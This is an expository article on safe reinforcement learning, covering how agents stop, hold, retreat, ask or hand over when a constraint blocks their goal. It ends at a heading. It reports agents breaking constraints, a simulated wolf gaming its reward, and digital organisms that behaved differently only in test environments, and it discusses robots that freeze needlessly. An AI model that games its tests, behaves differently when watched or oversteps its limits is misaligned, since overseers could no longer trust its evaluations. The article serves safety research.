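# How learned agents fall back when a safety constraint blocks the goal

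## What it means for a constraint to block the goal, and what an agent can do then

A learned agent is a robot or program whose behaviour comes largely from training rather than hand-written rules. Its designers give it a goal and usually limit how it may pursue it. Most of the time the agent can reach the goal within those limits, but sometimes every remaining way of reaching it breaks one. The agent may then stop, hold still, go back, ask for help, pass control to someone else, or carry on regardless. Researchers in robotics, AI safety and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a numerical score) study which of these happens and why.

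Suppose a delivery robot is carrying a parcel to a room at the far end of a corridor, but people are standing across the corridor's whole width and there is no other route. The robot's *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that it uses to choose its next movement from its sensor readings. During training, the policy earned *reward*, a number that went up when a parcel arrived and perhaps down a little for each second of delay. The *safety constraint*, which is separate from the reward, is that the robot must not touch anyone. While people block the corridor, the constraint rules out every movement that would earn the reward. Whatever the robot does instead of pursuing the delivery is its *fallback*.

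Real delivery robots get into this position. *Crowbar attacks, kid mischief, dog pee* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) describes a group of them that stopped behind a pile of discarded electric scooters on a university campus in Los Angeles. Students tried to clear the scooters away and grew irritated when the robots stayed put, probably without realising that the robots would not move while people kept crossing in front of them. In Pennsylvania, the law requires delivery robots to give way to pedestrians, according to the Hindustan Times' *Retired college professor, 78, arrested for blocking delivery robot in Philadelphia*. The professor stands in front of the robots as a protest and estimates that she typically holds them up for 10 to 15 minutes.

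Roboticists call the general difficulty the freezing robot problem, which *Look Further* (2026) describes as a robot's inability to move among people because its policy is too conservative. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains one cause. The robot cautiously predicts where each person nearby might step, and together the predictions cover all the free floor. Better prediction alone does not solve this, because even a robot that knew everyone's path exactly could freeze in a dense crowd if it had no model of how people and robots make room for each other. So the corridor may look blocked when the robot could get through. A robot that gives up a goal it could have reached within the constraint is showing *over-conservatism*, and an observer who sees only the stationary robot cannot easily tell that from a correct decision to wait.

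### When a constraint binds

A constraint is *binding* when the agent could achieve more of its goal without it. For example, a rule against touching people doesn't affect a delivery robot in an empty corridor, but it prevents the delivery if the corridor is too crowded to pass through without touching anyone.

Optimisation theory measures this exactly with the *Lagrange multiplier*, or shadow price, which is the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the limit is loosened. In the course notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) gives the example of minimising (x − 2)² with x no greater than 1. The best choice is x = 1 and the multiplier is 2, so moving the bound from 1 to 1.01 lowers the result by about 0.02. Lee also shows that a solution can lie exactly on the limit even when loosening it would gain nothing. Minimising (x −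 3)² with x no greater than 3 gives x = 3, but the multiplier is zero. Some textbooks would call that constraint binding too, but here the word applies only where loosening the limit would help.

For an agent that acts over many steps, the standard model is the *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). The agent looks for the policy π that solves

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

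Here t counts time steps from zero, and Σ sums over all of them. The state sₜ is the situation at step t, and aₜ is the action the agent takes then. The policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward function r scores progress towards the goal. The cost function c records violations, for example 1 for every step in which the robot touches someone and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. E is the average over all the ways events might unfold under the policy, and d is the *cost limit*, the amount of violation the problem allows.

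The corridor becomes a very small CMDP if the robot has one choice on each trip, to wait or to push through. Waiting earns nothing and touches nobody, while pushing through earns 10 points and touches someone on one trip in five. With a limit of 0.05 contacts per trip, the best policy is to push through on a randomly chosen quarter of trips, which earns an average of 2.5 points per trip. Raising the limit to 0.06 raises the average to 3, so the shadow price is 50 points per contact. Once the limit reaches 0.2, the robot can push through every time and the constraint no longer binds.

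The best policy under a constraint is generally random, not just with these numbers. *Next Best Action* (2026) notes the same when dividing a marketing budget among customers. Still, a robot that waits on three trips and pushes through on the fourth, in identical conditions, is probably not what anyone meant by "do not touch people", and the fault lies in the cost limit.

### Hard limits and budgets

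A cost limit above zero is a *budget*, which allows some violation on average, while a *hard limit* allows none. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) give battery charge as a natural case for a budget and collisions with people as one for a hard limit. They write the hard limit as a requirement that the probability of ever entering a costly state be zero. Setting d = 0 in the formula above is equivalent, because costs cannot be negative and so an average of zero rules out even rare violations. They point out that most earlier research trained agents with a positive limit, such as 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a common set of simulated tasks. They argue that a positive limit makes no sense when each unit of cost stands for a catastrophe.

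One intermediate version is the *chance constraint*, which caps the probability that any violation occurs during a run. It is among the seven formulations compared in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024). A budget can also enforce this cap. If every unsafe step costs 1 and later steps count in full, the probability of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping the expected number below 0.01 keeps the probability below 1%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the argument to discounted costs, where the guarantee has a small gap that vanishes as the discount factor γ approaches 1. However, a low probability of violation does not guarantee a low expected number of unsafe steps. A robot that leans on someone for fifty steps in one of every hundred trips has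 a 1% chance of violation per trip but an expected count of 0.5.

Averages also hide which situations the violations occur in. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, object that a policy can meet its budget by behaving well in common situations while taking high risks in rare ones. They would apply the limit in every situation the policy can reach, but they would not forbid every risky state. In their example, another corridor, two vehicles meet in a narrow passage, and entering is riskier than yielding because neither vehicle can be sure what the other will do. If every risky state were forbidden, the agent would never enter and so could never learn to negotiate the passage safely.

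### What each fallback needs

The list of fallbacks omits "do nothing" because doing nothing can have very different outcomes. A car at 100 kilometres per hour whose controller stops sending commands travels about 28 metres in the next second. A software agent that quits halfway through a transfer between two accounts in a database may have debited one without crediting the other. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In one test, the prohibited task was to place a wine bottle on a rack, and the robot was already holding the bottle. Some networks left the task unfinished by dropping it. A test that records only whether the bottle reached the rack would score dropping the bottle the same as holding it.

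*Stopping* is safe only if the agent can stay where it is without causing harm for as long as it is stopped. Futurism's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* describes two delivery robots in Hollywood that stopped beside emergency workers attending to a man in distress. One backed out after half a minute. The other stayed less than a foot from the group for about three minutes, until the responders wheeled the man away. For automated road vehicles, engineers specify a stable stopped state in advance, called the *minimal risk condition*. A stationary machine can also confuse the people around it. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes an airport robot that stopped in front of pedestrians who could not tell whether it was yielding or stuck. They walked around it on both sides, and moments later it started moving again.

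An agent that is *holding*, unlike one that has stopped, keeps working to maintain its present state, for example by keeping a gripper closed or a drone hovering. Holding requires power, a grip or position that will last, and eventually someone to end the hold. Before training anything, Liu and colleagues ran a scripted hold from candidate points partway through each task. They used their method only on tasks where the hold prevented completion and no physical accident occurred.

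*Retreating* is possible only if the agent still has a way back. Many learning methods assume that an agent can get from any state to any other, but Wachi and colleagues point out that this often fails in practice, since an agent may be unable to recover on its own after a catastrophic action. The agent should therefore check for a way back before taking a step that would remove it. The database agent can retreat only if it, or the database, kept a record of the old values.

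*Asking* works when the listener can hear, understand and move. Cheon and Shin (2026), in *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, walked alongside delivery robots in two districts of Seoul and found that the robots rarely moved aside. Instead, they sounded a car horn or played a polite recorded request, and people made way. The robots aimed these signals almost exclusively at humans, according to *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026). One honked repeatedly at a person absorbed in a phone but silently went around a barking dog. A request also has to include enough information. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a trial of a guide robot for blind people, the robot got stuck against a slanted wall and kept announcing an obstacle. Helpers came and moved it only after the user explained what was wrong.

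*Handing over* needs a recipient who is paying attention, knows the situation and has time to act. Almost every delivery-robot company now lets its machines drive themselves and has human supervisors step in only when necessary, as Engadget reports in *The biggest issues with delivery robots are exactly what you'd think*. Waiting a minute for a supervisor is usually safe for a robot on a quiet pavement, but not for a car in a motorway lane. Handing over and asking both take time, so the agent needs a way to stop, hold or retreat safely while it waits.

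An agent's fallback can come from the policy itself or from something outside it. Liu and colleagues trained the policy itself to produce holding commands whenever it encounters the prohibited task. Zhou and colleagues describe the usual external scheme, in which the task policy proposes an action, a separate estimator predicts how much violation will follow, and a second policy chooses the action if the prediction exceeds the limit. The second policy may pick the nearest permitted action, or it may be a separately trained *recovery policy*. Another external fallback is a *shield*, a separate program that checks each proposed action and replaces any it classifies as unsafe. Engineers can inspect and test an external fallback on its own, but it helps only when its check is triggered, and Wagner and colleagues note that shields typically need an accurate model of how the world responds to actions.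 A fallback inside the policy doesn't need such a model, but the network must recognise the situation.

### Restraint, inability and confusion

When an agent does not reach a goal that requires breaking the constraint, the result may not be a success for safety. There are at least three possible explanations. The agent may have been able to reach the goal but not done so because of the constraint (*restraint*). It may have lacked the skill to reach the goal (*inability*). Or the constraint may have caused it to misread the task or lose track of what it was doing (*confusion*). These definitions do not depend on what the agent wants.

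*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans and issues commands, on *dead-end tasks*, where the agent can reach the goal only by breaking a stated constraint. In one task, the agent must recover a code from a helpdesk ticket that its account cannot open. A hidden function would let it reassign the ticket to itself and read the code, but the instructions forbid changing who owns a ticket. Each task also has a version with the same environment and goal but without the restriction.

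If an agent finds the code in eight of ten unrestricted runs but only one of ten restricted runs, inability cannot account for most of the drop. The one restricted success must be a violation, since no permitted route exists. In each of the nine failures, the agent may have held back, become confused, or violated the restriction by reassigning the ticket and then failed to write down the code. Caldwell and colleagues therefore had a second AI system read the full record of actions in every restricted run that ended without the code. In some runs on the helpdesk task, the agent discovered the same internal functions and then stopped without calling any of them, which is much better evidence of restraint than a missing code. A restricted task that does have a permitted route would be a further control, because a confused agent should often fail there too, while a restrained one should finish.

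Unrestricted runs also guard against mistaking an agent's weakness for adherence to the constraint. A weak agent may never cross the boundary simply because it never gets near it. Caldwell and colleagues therefore report capability and adherence separately.

The corridor robot raises the same difficulty. It may be standing still because its policy gives way to people, because its planner cannot find a gap that exists, or because it has mistaken a poster for a person. Clearing the corridor would not distinguish the first two explanations, since the robot would drive on in either case. Lifting the constraint in simulation, or putting the robot in a crowd with a known safe gap, would be more informative.

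### Conditions the agent did not train in

An agent that shows restraint in testing may not show it in other conditions. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions an agent trained in and those it meets later. The surroundings may differ, such as poor light or an unfamiliar building, or people may behave differently. For example, a robot that has only met crowds that disperse within a minute has no experience of a protester who intends to stay.

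The agent's own actions can also produce a shift. Each action helps determine which states come next, so a policy that declines a task at the outset never visits the states halfway through it. Liu and colleagues tested those states by letting an unmodified policy begin a prohibited task, turning on a stove, and then switching control to policies that had learned to suppress the task. Some of these policies left the stove off when they started from the beginning, but turned it on in nearly every run after an early switch and in every run after a midway switch. This kind of shift is easy to miss because an evaluation that always starts from the beginning would not detect these failures.

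### What the evidence has to answer

Does the agent fall back when the constraint blocks its goal? Does it still do so in conditions it did not train in? Which aspects of the reward or of how the designers wrote the constraint determine the outcome?

No single kind of study can answer all three. Mathematical theory can establish which behaviour is best for a given reward and constraint, and sometimes that a fallback is safe, but training may not find the best policy and the real world may not fit the assumptions. In simulation, researchers can change one factor at a time over thousands of runs and let violations happen harmlessly, but only in the conditions they thought to simulate. Experiments on physical robots include real momentum, grip and sensor error, but usually cover only a handful of tasks. Tests of language-model agents use constraints in ordinary language and leave a full record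 of actions, so researchers can look for restraint directly, but these tests don't establish how far the results carry over to deployed agents. Records of deployed systems cover real use, which matters most in the end, but they rarely include a comparison run without the constraint, and they over-represent incidents that somebody noticed and reported.

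## What the reward and the constraint make it optimal to do

An agent that optimises perfectly falls back when every way of carrying on either scores lower than falling back or breaks a limit. We can work out when that happens with a little arithmetic, which helps distinguish two failures that look alike from outside. Training may miss the best policy, as it often does in practice, or it may find the best policy for a badly written reward or constraint, in which case more training will not help.

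### The threshold for giving up

The simplest case has one decision and three outcomes. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for a fallback, where c is between 0 and 1. The fallback might be declining to answer a maths problem, restoring a database to an earlier state or passing the task to another model. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its average reward is p, while the fallback's reward is always c. The agent should therefore attempt the task only if p is greater than c. With c = 0.8, an agent with a 70% chance of success should stop, and one with a 90% chance should go ahead.

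When only success earns a reward, c is zero and attempting the goal is always better than stopping. An attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success earns 0.001 on average, while stopping earns nothing. An agent trained this way will take the long shot however small its chance, because doing so maximizes the expected value of the reward its designers chose.

The rule depends on the outcomes the scorer records. In a dead-end task, a scorer that catches every violation marks every attempt as an error, so stopping is best for any fallback reward c above zero. But if the agent can reach the forbidden goal on 80% of attempts and the scorer misses the violation half the time, an attempt earns 0.4 on average, and a fallback reward of 0.3 is too small to make stopping best.

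Arora and colleagues found that training directly on the average reward was unreliable, so they trained on (1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error)), which has a slightly different optimum. If the agent would solve a task with probability p by trying, it is still optimal to try every time when p is at least c. When p is below c, it is optimal to try on a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of runs, which holds the error rate at 1 − c. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.1, the agent should try on about 22% of runs and fall back on the rest, whereas under the original reward it should always fall back.

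### Crossing a hazard

Suppose a robot has to cross a road to reach its goal. Nine times in ten it gets across and receives a reward of 1. One time in ten a car has to brake hard for it, which violates the safety constraint and ends the run with a reward of 0. If the robot stops at the kerb, the run also ends with a reward of 0. With no further incentive, the robot should cross, because crossing yields an average reward of 0.9 and stopping yields 0.

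One way to deter the robot from crossing is to subtract a penalty K for each violation. The average reward for crossing is then 0.9 − 0.1K, which equals the reward of 0 for stopping when K = 9. The robot should always cross if K is below 9 and never cross if K is above 9. This threshold is equivalent to the earlier one, because adding K to every reward and dividing by 1 + K turns the rewards 1, 0 and −K into 1, K/(1 + K) and 0. With K = 9, the reward for stopping becomes 0.9.

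A CMDP limits the expected number of violations instead of penalizing them in the reward. If the robot crosses on a fraction x of runs, it earns an average reward of 0.9x and commits an average of 0.1x violations per run. With a limit of 0.05, the optimal policy crosses on half of runs, for an average reward of 0.45. Raising the limit by 0.01, to 0.06, would let the robot cross on 60% of runs and increase its average reward by 0.09, to 0.54, so the Lagrange multiplier is 0.09/0.01 = 9. A limit of zero forbids crossing, and a limit of 0.1 or more has no effect.

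A fixed penalty of 9 does not reproduce the half-and-half policy, even though the multiplier equals this critical penalty. At K = 9, crossing, stopping and every mixture of the two earn zero, so the half-and-half policy is optimal, but so are always crossing and never crossing. No other fixed penalty reproduces the half-and-half policy any better.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives the general reason. Once the penalty is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary decision process with a single reward, which always has a best policy that involves no randomness. If only a randomised policy solves the constrained problem, the fixed penalty can at most make that policy tie with others that exceed the limit or use less than it allows. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, also show that stationary rewards, which depend only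 on the current state and action, cannot express a class of goals that includes constrained ones. Randomising can also be necessary when the agent makes a sequence of decisions. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has an example with three states. In each state, the agent can stay put, with no reward or cost, or move, with an uncertain reward and cost. When average cost is limited to 0.2, the best policy sometimes stays and sometimes moves in every state.

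Training methods get round this by adjusting the penalty multiplier as the policy changes. The blog post compares the problem to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even against an opponent who always chooses at random, but an opponent who adapts can exploit any strategy except choosing at random. Similarly, at a multiplier of 9, only the half-and-half policy uses up the limit exactly and so leaves the multiplier unchanged. In the post's simulation of a similar one-state problem, the policy settled at half and half when the multiplier moved faster than the policy. When the policy moved faster, it kept swinging between its two extremes, which in the road example would be always crossing and never crossing.

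### Waiting costs and early endings

So far the robot could stop and end the run without losing reward. Suppose instead that it has to wait at the kerb for 200 steps if it doesn't cross, and that each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward to encourage prompt delivery. Not crossing now gives a reward of −2. Crossing is worse only if 0.9 − 0.1K is less than −2, so the penalty K has to exceed 29. A designer who set the penalty at 10 and later added the small deduction for delay would have made crossing optimal again without changing anything labelled as safety. The deduction doesn't change how much crossing an explicit limit allows. A limit of zero still forbids crossing and a limit of 0.05 still allows it half the time, though the multiplier rises from 9 to 29.

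Step penalties can make a violation optimal even when the agent has no chance of reaching the goal. If the traffic never clears, driving into the road always causes a violation. Suppose the violation carries a penalty of 1 and ends the run, while waiting out the 200 steps carries a total penalty of 2. The optimal policy is then to drive out immediately. Driving out would no longer be optimal if the violation penalty were above 2, the wait were shorter than 100 steps, or the robot could end the run by stopping. Discounting can also change the result. At γ = 0.99, the total penalty for waiting falls to about 0.87, which is less than the penalty for the violation, so the robot should wait.

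A simulated wolf that became famous on the Chinese web did much the same. According to ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, the wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a boulder and lost 0.1 for every second of delay. After 20,000 rounds of training, it had learned to run into the boulder and end the game. One of the designers, who goes by Sdust, blamed too little training, and with more of it the wolf did learn to catch sheep. This fits the threshold rule, because hitting the boulder loses as many points as ten seconds of chasing, so a 30-second chase is worth starting only if the chance of a catch is above 20%. Crashing was the best choice while the wolf hunted poorly, and chasing became the better choice as its skill improved. If the sheep had been impossible to catch, more training would presumably have taught the wolf to crash sooner.

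ChinAI also describes an older case in which pausing avoided the loss. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms copied themselves, so after each mutation his system measured the mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment and continue outside it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some passed the test. This was simulated evolution, but the same incentive exists in reinforcement learning, where restraint is optimal only during testing if the penalty applies only then.

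### How large a penalty has to be

A small deduction for delay can raise the right penalty from 9 to 29, so designers need a way to calculate that penalty. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) looked for the smallest penalty that makes an optimal agent as unlikely as possible to end in an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are. They start with a chain of four states in which the goal is two steps from the start and an unsafe state is one step away. Each step deducts 1 from the agent's reward. If entering the unsafe state also deducts only 1, the optimal agent goes straight there, because it would lose more by walking to the goal. The penalty has to exceed 2 for the goal to be the better choice. If the last step to the goal sometimes fails and the agent has to repeat it, the penalty has to be larger.

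Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The *diameter* D is the longest expected time to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. The *controllability* C measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. For any two policies, take the state where their chances of ending safely differ most, and record that difference. C is the smallest such difference over all pairs. When the highest reward for a single step is zero or more, the penalty is

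K = (R_max − R_min) × D / C

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards for a single step. A long task gives the agent more reward to gain, or more cost to escape, by ending in the wrong place. Low controllability means that a safer policy avoids few extra violations, so each one has to count for more.

In the original road example, rewards range from 0 to 1, the run takes one step, and stopping improves the chance of a safe ending from 0.9 to 1. The formula gives a penalty of 1 × 1 / 0.1 = 10, which is enough, since anything above 9 deters crossing. A penalty of 9.5 would also work, which contradicts Nangue Tasse and colleagues' converse claim that any penalty smaller than the formula's leaves the optimal policy unsafe. In some of their own results for the four-state chain, a smaller penalty was also sufficient. The formula is better read as a safe upper estimate, which can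 be very loose. If the robot has to choose at the start between crossing and waiting 200 steps at a loss of 0.01 each, the formula gives 1.01 × 200 / 0.1 = 2,020, although anything above 29 would be enough.

An oversized penalty slows learning. Calculating D and C exactly is also impractical in large environments, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues have the agent estimate the penalty during training, as the gap between the lowest and highest values it has predicted for any state. They tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a target among hazards, where any collision ended the run with a reward of −1. Agents that kept the −1 learned short, risky runs with high returns and many collisions. Agents that used the estimated penalty collided far less often and had somewhat lower returns. Two algorithms with an explicit cost limit of zero also collided often, because they failed to reach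 the optimum, where a zero limit rules out collisions.

The method covers only violations that end the run. It also treats every unsafe state as equally bad, so damage to an ornament counts the same as an injury to a child.

### What each kind of limit permits

With an explicit limit, the designer doesn't have to set a penalty for violations, but how they define the limit matters just as much. The table gives the optimal policy in the original road example for each definition, with the limit set to 0.05.

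| What the designer limits to 0.05 | How often the robot should cross |
|---|---|
| Average number of violations per run | Half of runs |
| Probability of any violation during a run | Half of runs |
| Average number of violations in the worst tenth of runs | One run in 20 |
| Expected further violations after any action the policy takes | Never |
| Number of violations in every single run | Never |

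The average is the weakest of these, because good runs can offset terrible ones. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, describe a policy with no cost in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, although one run in ten reaches four times that limit. They propose looking at the average cost over the worst tenth of runs, which here is 100. When they trained five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a limit of 25, this figure was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Nearly all of those policies also broke the limit on average, so these results reflect training more than the constraint. A clearer example is one algorithm that met the limit on the easiest task, with an average cost of 19, but averaged 139 over its worst tenth of runs.

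Limiting the probability of any violation has the same effect as limiting the average number of violations when a run has one crossing, but it can allow more violations when there are several. Suppose each run now includes ten crossings with the same odds, and a violation no longer ends the run. Under a 5% cap on the probability of any violation, the optimal policy is to attempt the first crossing on half of runs. If it goes well, the robot stops for the rest of the run. If a car has to brake, the robot makes all nine remaining crossings, because further violations in that run don't count toward the cap. This policy earns an average of 0.855 per run, compared with 0.45 under a limit of 0.05 on the average number of violations, and it commits nearly twice as many violations.

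Wachi and colleagues note that most work on this kind of cap uses approximations or extra assumptions, and a common substitute is a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps. In the ten-crossing example, this limit is safer because it rules out the policy that stops avoiding unsafe steps after its first one.

A cap that has to hold in every run produces the opposite behaviour. If the designer allows at most one violation in any run, the optimal robot keeps crossing until a car brakes and then stops for good. This at least resembles caution, although about 65% of runs would include a violation.

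The stricter alternative applies the limit throughout the run. In the uniformly constrained model of Zhou and colleagues, the limit covers the expected further violations after every action the policy takes with positive probability, in every state it reaches. Crossing carries an expected 0.1 violations, so a limit of 0.05 forbids it and a limit of 0.1 allows it every time. Tossing a coin at the kerb no longer helps, because the limit applies to the violations expected after the robot decides to cross, without averaging in the runs where it stayed.

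In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) instead apply the limit before the agent chooses its next action. The expected further cost must stay within a bound after every sequence of events that could have led to the current state. At the kerb, the half-and-half policy still meets a bound of 0.05, since its expected further cost is 0.05. But if the model includes a separate state for being on the road, the expected further cost there is 0.1, so applying the same bound in that state rules out ever entering it. Whether the robot may cross can therefore depend on how finely the designer divides the crossing into states.

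In their model, a policy can also earn more reward if it uses memory. In one example, a run begins in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to the same third state, where a risky action earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. The bound on further cost is zero after the first starting state and 1 after the second. A policy that depends only on the current state can't distinguish the two cases, so it can never take the risky action. A policy that also depends on the starting state can take the action only when the run began in the second state. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately best policy without memory is NP-hard, which means that probably no efficient method exists. For policies with memory, they give an efficient algorithm that comes as close as required to the best reward and to meeting every bound.

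### When no policy meets the limit

An optimal policy exists under these constraints only if at least one policy satisfies them. Suppose the robot is already on the road when a lorry appears. Continuing leads to a violation 30% of the time and otherwise earns 1, while backing up leads to a violation 20% of the time and earns nothing. With a limit of 0.1, no policy is permitted, so the CMDP has no solution. The agent's behaviour then depends on the algorithm.

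Under a fixed penalty, the agent keeps trading reward against violations. Continuing earns 0.7 − 0.3K and backing up earns −0.2K, so it should continue if K is below 7 and back up if K is above 7. An adjustable multiplier instead keeps rising during training for as long as the policy exceeds the limit. The blog post on constrained decision processes explains that the multiplier corresponding to an unmet constraint is infinite. Eventually the difference in violations outweighs any difference in reward, which here favours backing up. Wagner and colleagues build this priority of violations over reward into their method. They prove that an idealised version, in a problem with finitely many states and actions, converges to the lowest achievable cost, and then to the best reward among policies with that cost. The result holds even when zero cost is unachievable.

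Other algorithms leave the choice of fallback to the designer. The algorithm in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) estimates how the environment works and recalculates its policy at intervals. Whenever the calculation has no solution, the algorithm switches to a policy fixed before learning began, which works as a fallback only if the designer chose it for that purpose.

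Many guarantees assume that the problem does not arise. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, with high probability, their agent stays within its expected-cost limit throughout learning. The proof requires that some policy keeps the expected cost strictly below the limit, by some margin, under every initially plausible model of the environment. They observe that without such prior knowledge no policy can be certified as safe. The guarantee therefore cannot apply to a limit of zero, because costs are never negative and no policy can have an expected cost below zero.

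Designers can sometimes check in advance whether any policy can satisfy the constraint. With a single limit on average cost, they only need to find the policy with the lowest average cost and compare that cost with the limit. The check becomes much harder if the policy must not randomise, and the blog post gives a proof that this version is NP-hard with more than one constraint. People may well insist on a policy that doesn't randomise, because a company would struggle to justify a vehicle that decided by chance whether to pull out.

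### Penalties or explicit constraints

Nangue Tasse and colleagues argue for penalties partly because they are simpler to use than constraints. A cost function can take as much work to design as a reward function, and a constrained agent also needs a limit and a special learning method. They would rather correct the reward and use any standard algorithm. They appeal to the *reward hypothesis*, the idea that maximising the expected total of a single number can express any goal or purpose. The hypothesis holds only for goals that meet certain conditions, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify exactly in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

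Constrained goals are the usual counterexample, since no fixed penalty singles out the half-and-half policy, but they are a much weaker one when the constraint is a hard limit rather than a budget. In the road example, any penalty above 9 gives the same optimal policy as a limit of zero. The same holds in any problem with finitely many states and actions, provided that some policy avoids violations altogether and the penalty is large enough. In principle, then, a penalty works as well as a hard limit for someone who wants a robot never to cause a violation.

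The equivalence can fail when the agent chooses from a continuous range. Suppose a robot picks a speed v between 0 and 1, earns a reward of v, and causes a violation with probability v². If each violation carries a penalty K, the best speed is 1/(2K), so a penalty of 10 gives a speed of 0.05 and a violation on one run in 400. A limit of zero on the violation probability stops the robot, while a larger finite penalty only slows it further.

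A more practical objection is that a penalty has to be set for the particular reward. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues contrast the reward hypothesis with examples of agents that learned behaviour nobody had foreseen. In the road example, a penalty of 10 stopped working once there was a small penalty for waiting. An explicit limit means the same thing after such a change, and a designer can state it in violations per run without knowing how much a delivery is worth.

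Someone still has to choose the limit. Wagner and colleagues object that a positive limit often mixes the statement of the problem with a setting that engineers adjust to make an algorithm work. Their preferred limit of zero removes the choice but is unusable wherever some risk is unavoidable. With a limit of zero, a robot could never cross a road on which a car might have to brake once in a million crossings. If the designer wants it to cross there, the limit has to be positive. Applying that limit after every action prevents the robot from offsetting a dangerous crossing with safer ones.

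## When a fallback can be proved safe

A hard limit is useful only while the agent can still keep to it. The robot that was already on the road when a lorry appeared could not, and no penalty or multiplier could have changed that. Proofs that a fallback is safe therefore require that, in every state the agent enters, some available behaviour will keep it within the constraint from then on.

### Braking before the limit

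Suppose a car is travelling straight towards a wall at 20 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and it has no room to steer. Its braking distance is v²/(2b), where v is its speed and b is its deceleration, which gives 400/10 = 40 metres. If the wall is 30 metres away, the car hasn't touched anything yet, but it will hit the wall whatever its controller does. A fallback that waits until a collision looks imminent is therefore too late to prevent it.

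*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes *admissible* states, which break no constraint now, from *recoverable* states, from which the fallback can keep the system from ever breaking one. The car 30 metres from the wall is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one, because it needs more than 30 metres to stop.

A controller also needs a margin because it acts at intervals. If it makes a decision every half second, a car holding a speed of 20 metres per second moves 10 metres closer to the wall before the next chance to brake. If the car needs 40 metres to stop, it must therefore start braking when the wall is less than 50 metres away. A common way to build in this margin is to shrink the recoverable region by the most the system can change in one step.

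### Propose, check, fall back

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, turns the condition into a check that runs at every step. The learned policy proposes an action, and a program predicts the state that would follow, then simulates the fallback from there for a fixed number of steps. If the fallback reaches a state in which it can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still, without a violation on the way, the robot carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the fallback chooses the action.

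In the table, the car starts 77 metres away, and its learned policy always proposes holding the current speed. A proposal passes if the distance left after half a second at that speed is at least the braking distance.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance to wall (m) | Distance left if speed is held (m) | Braking distance (m) | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 77 | 67 | 40 | Holds speed |
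| 0.5 | 20 | 67 | 57 | 40 | Holds speed |
| 1.0 | 20 | 57 | 47 | 40 | Holds speed |
| 1.5 | 20 | 47 | 37 | 40 | Brakes |
| 2.0 | 17.5 | 37.6 | 28.9 | 30.6 | Brakes |
| 2.5 | 15 | 29.5 | 22.0 | 22.5 | Brakes |
| 3.0 | 12.5 | 22.6 | 16.4 | 15.6 | Holds speed |

At 3 seconds the car has slowed enough for the learned policy to regain control for one step. The fallback then takes over again and stops the car 0.75 metres from the wall.

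Bastani proves by induction that this always works. The robot starts in a recoverable state. If a proposal passes the check, the next state is recoverable too. If it fails, the robot is still in a recoverable state, so the fallback has a safe route from there, and the rest of that route remains available after the first step. Either way, the robot never enters a state from which the fallback would fail.

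The proof doesn't depend on how the learned policy behaves, so the policy could be badly trained or even random. The fallback can also be a trained network. Bastani suggests using reinforcement learning to train a recovery policy that brings a running robot to a standstill. The program checks every time whether the recovery policy would succeed, so a poor one makes more proposals fail the check but does not make the robot unsafe. In the extreme case, the fallback can only keep a stationary robot stationary, so only states of rest are recoverable and the robot never moves.

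Even a good fallback can make an agent over-conservative if it only stops. A car would stop in front of the wall even when it had room to steer around it. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) still use the emergency stop to test which states are recoverable, but rarely carry it out. When a proposed action fails the test, a planner searches for the most rewarding short sequence of actions that passes only through recoverable states. The robot stops only if the planner finds none. On 13 benchmark tasks, this method intervened 76% less often than the version that used the fallback directly, and earned 29% higher returns.

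### From aircraft to learning agents

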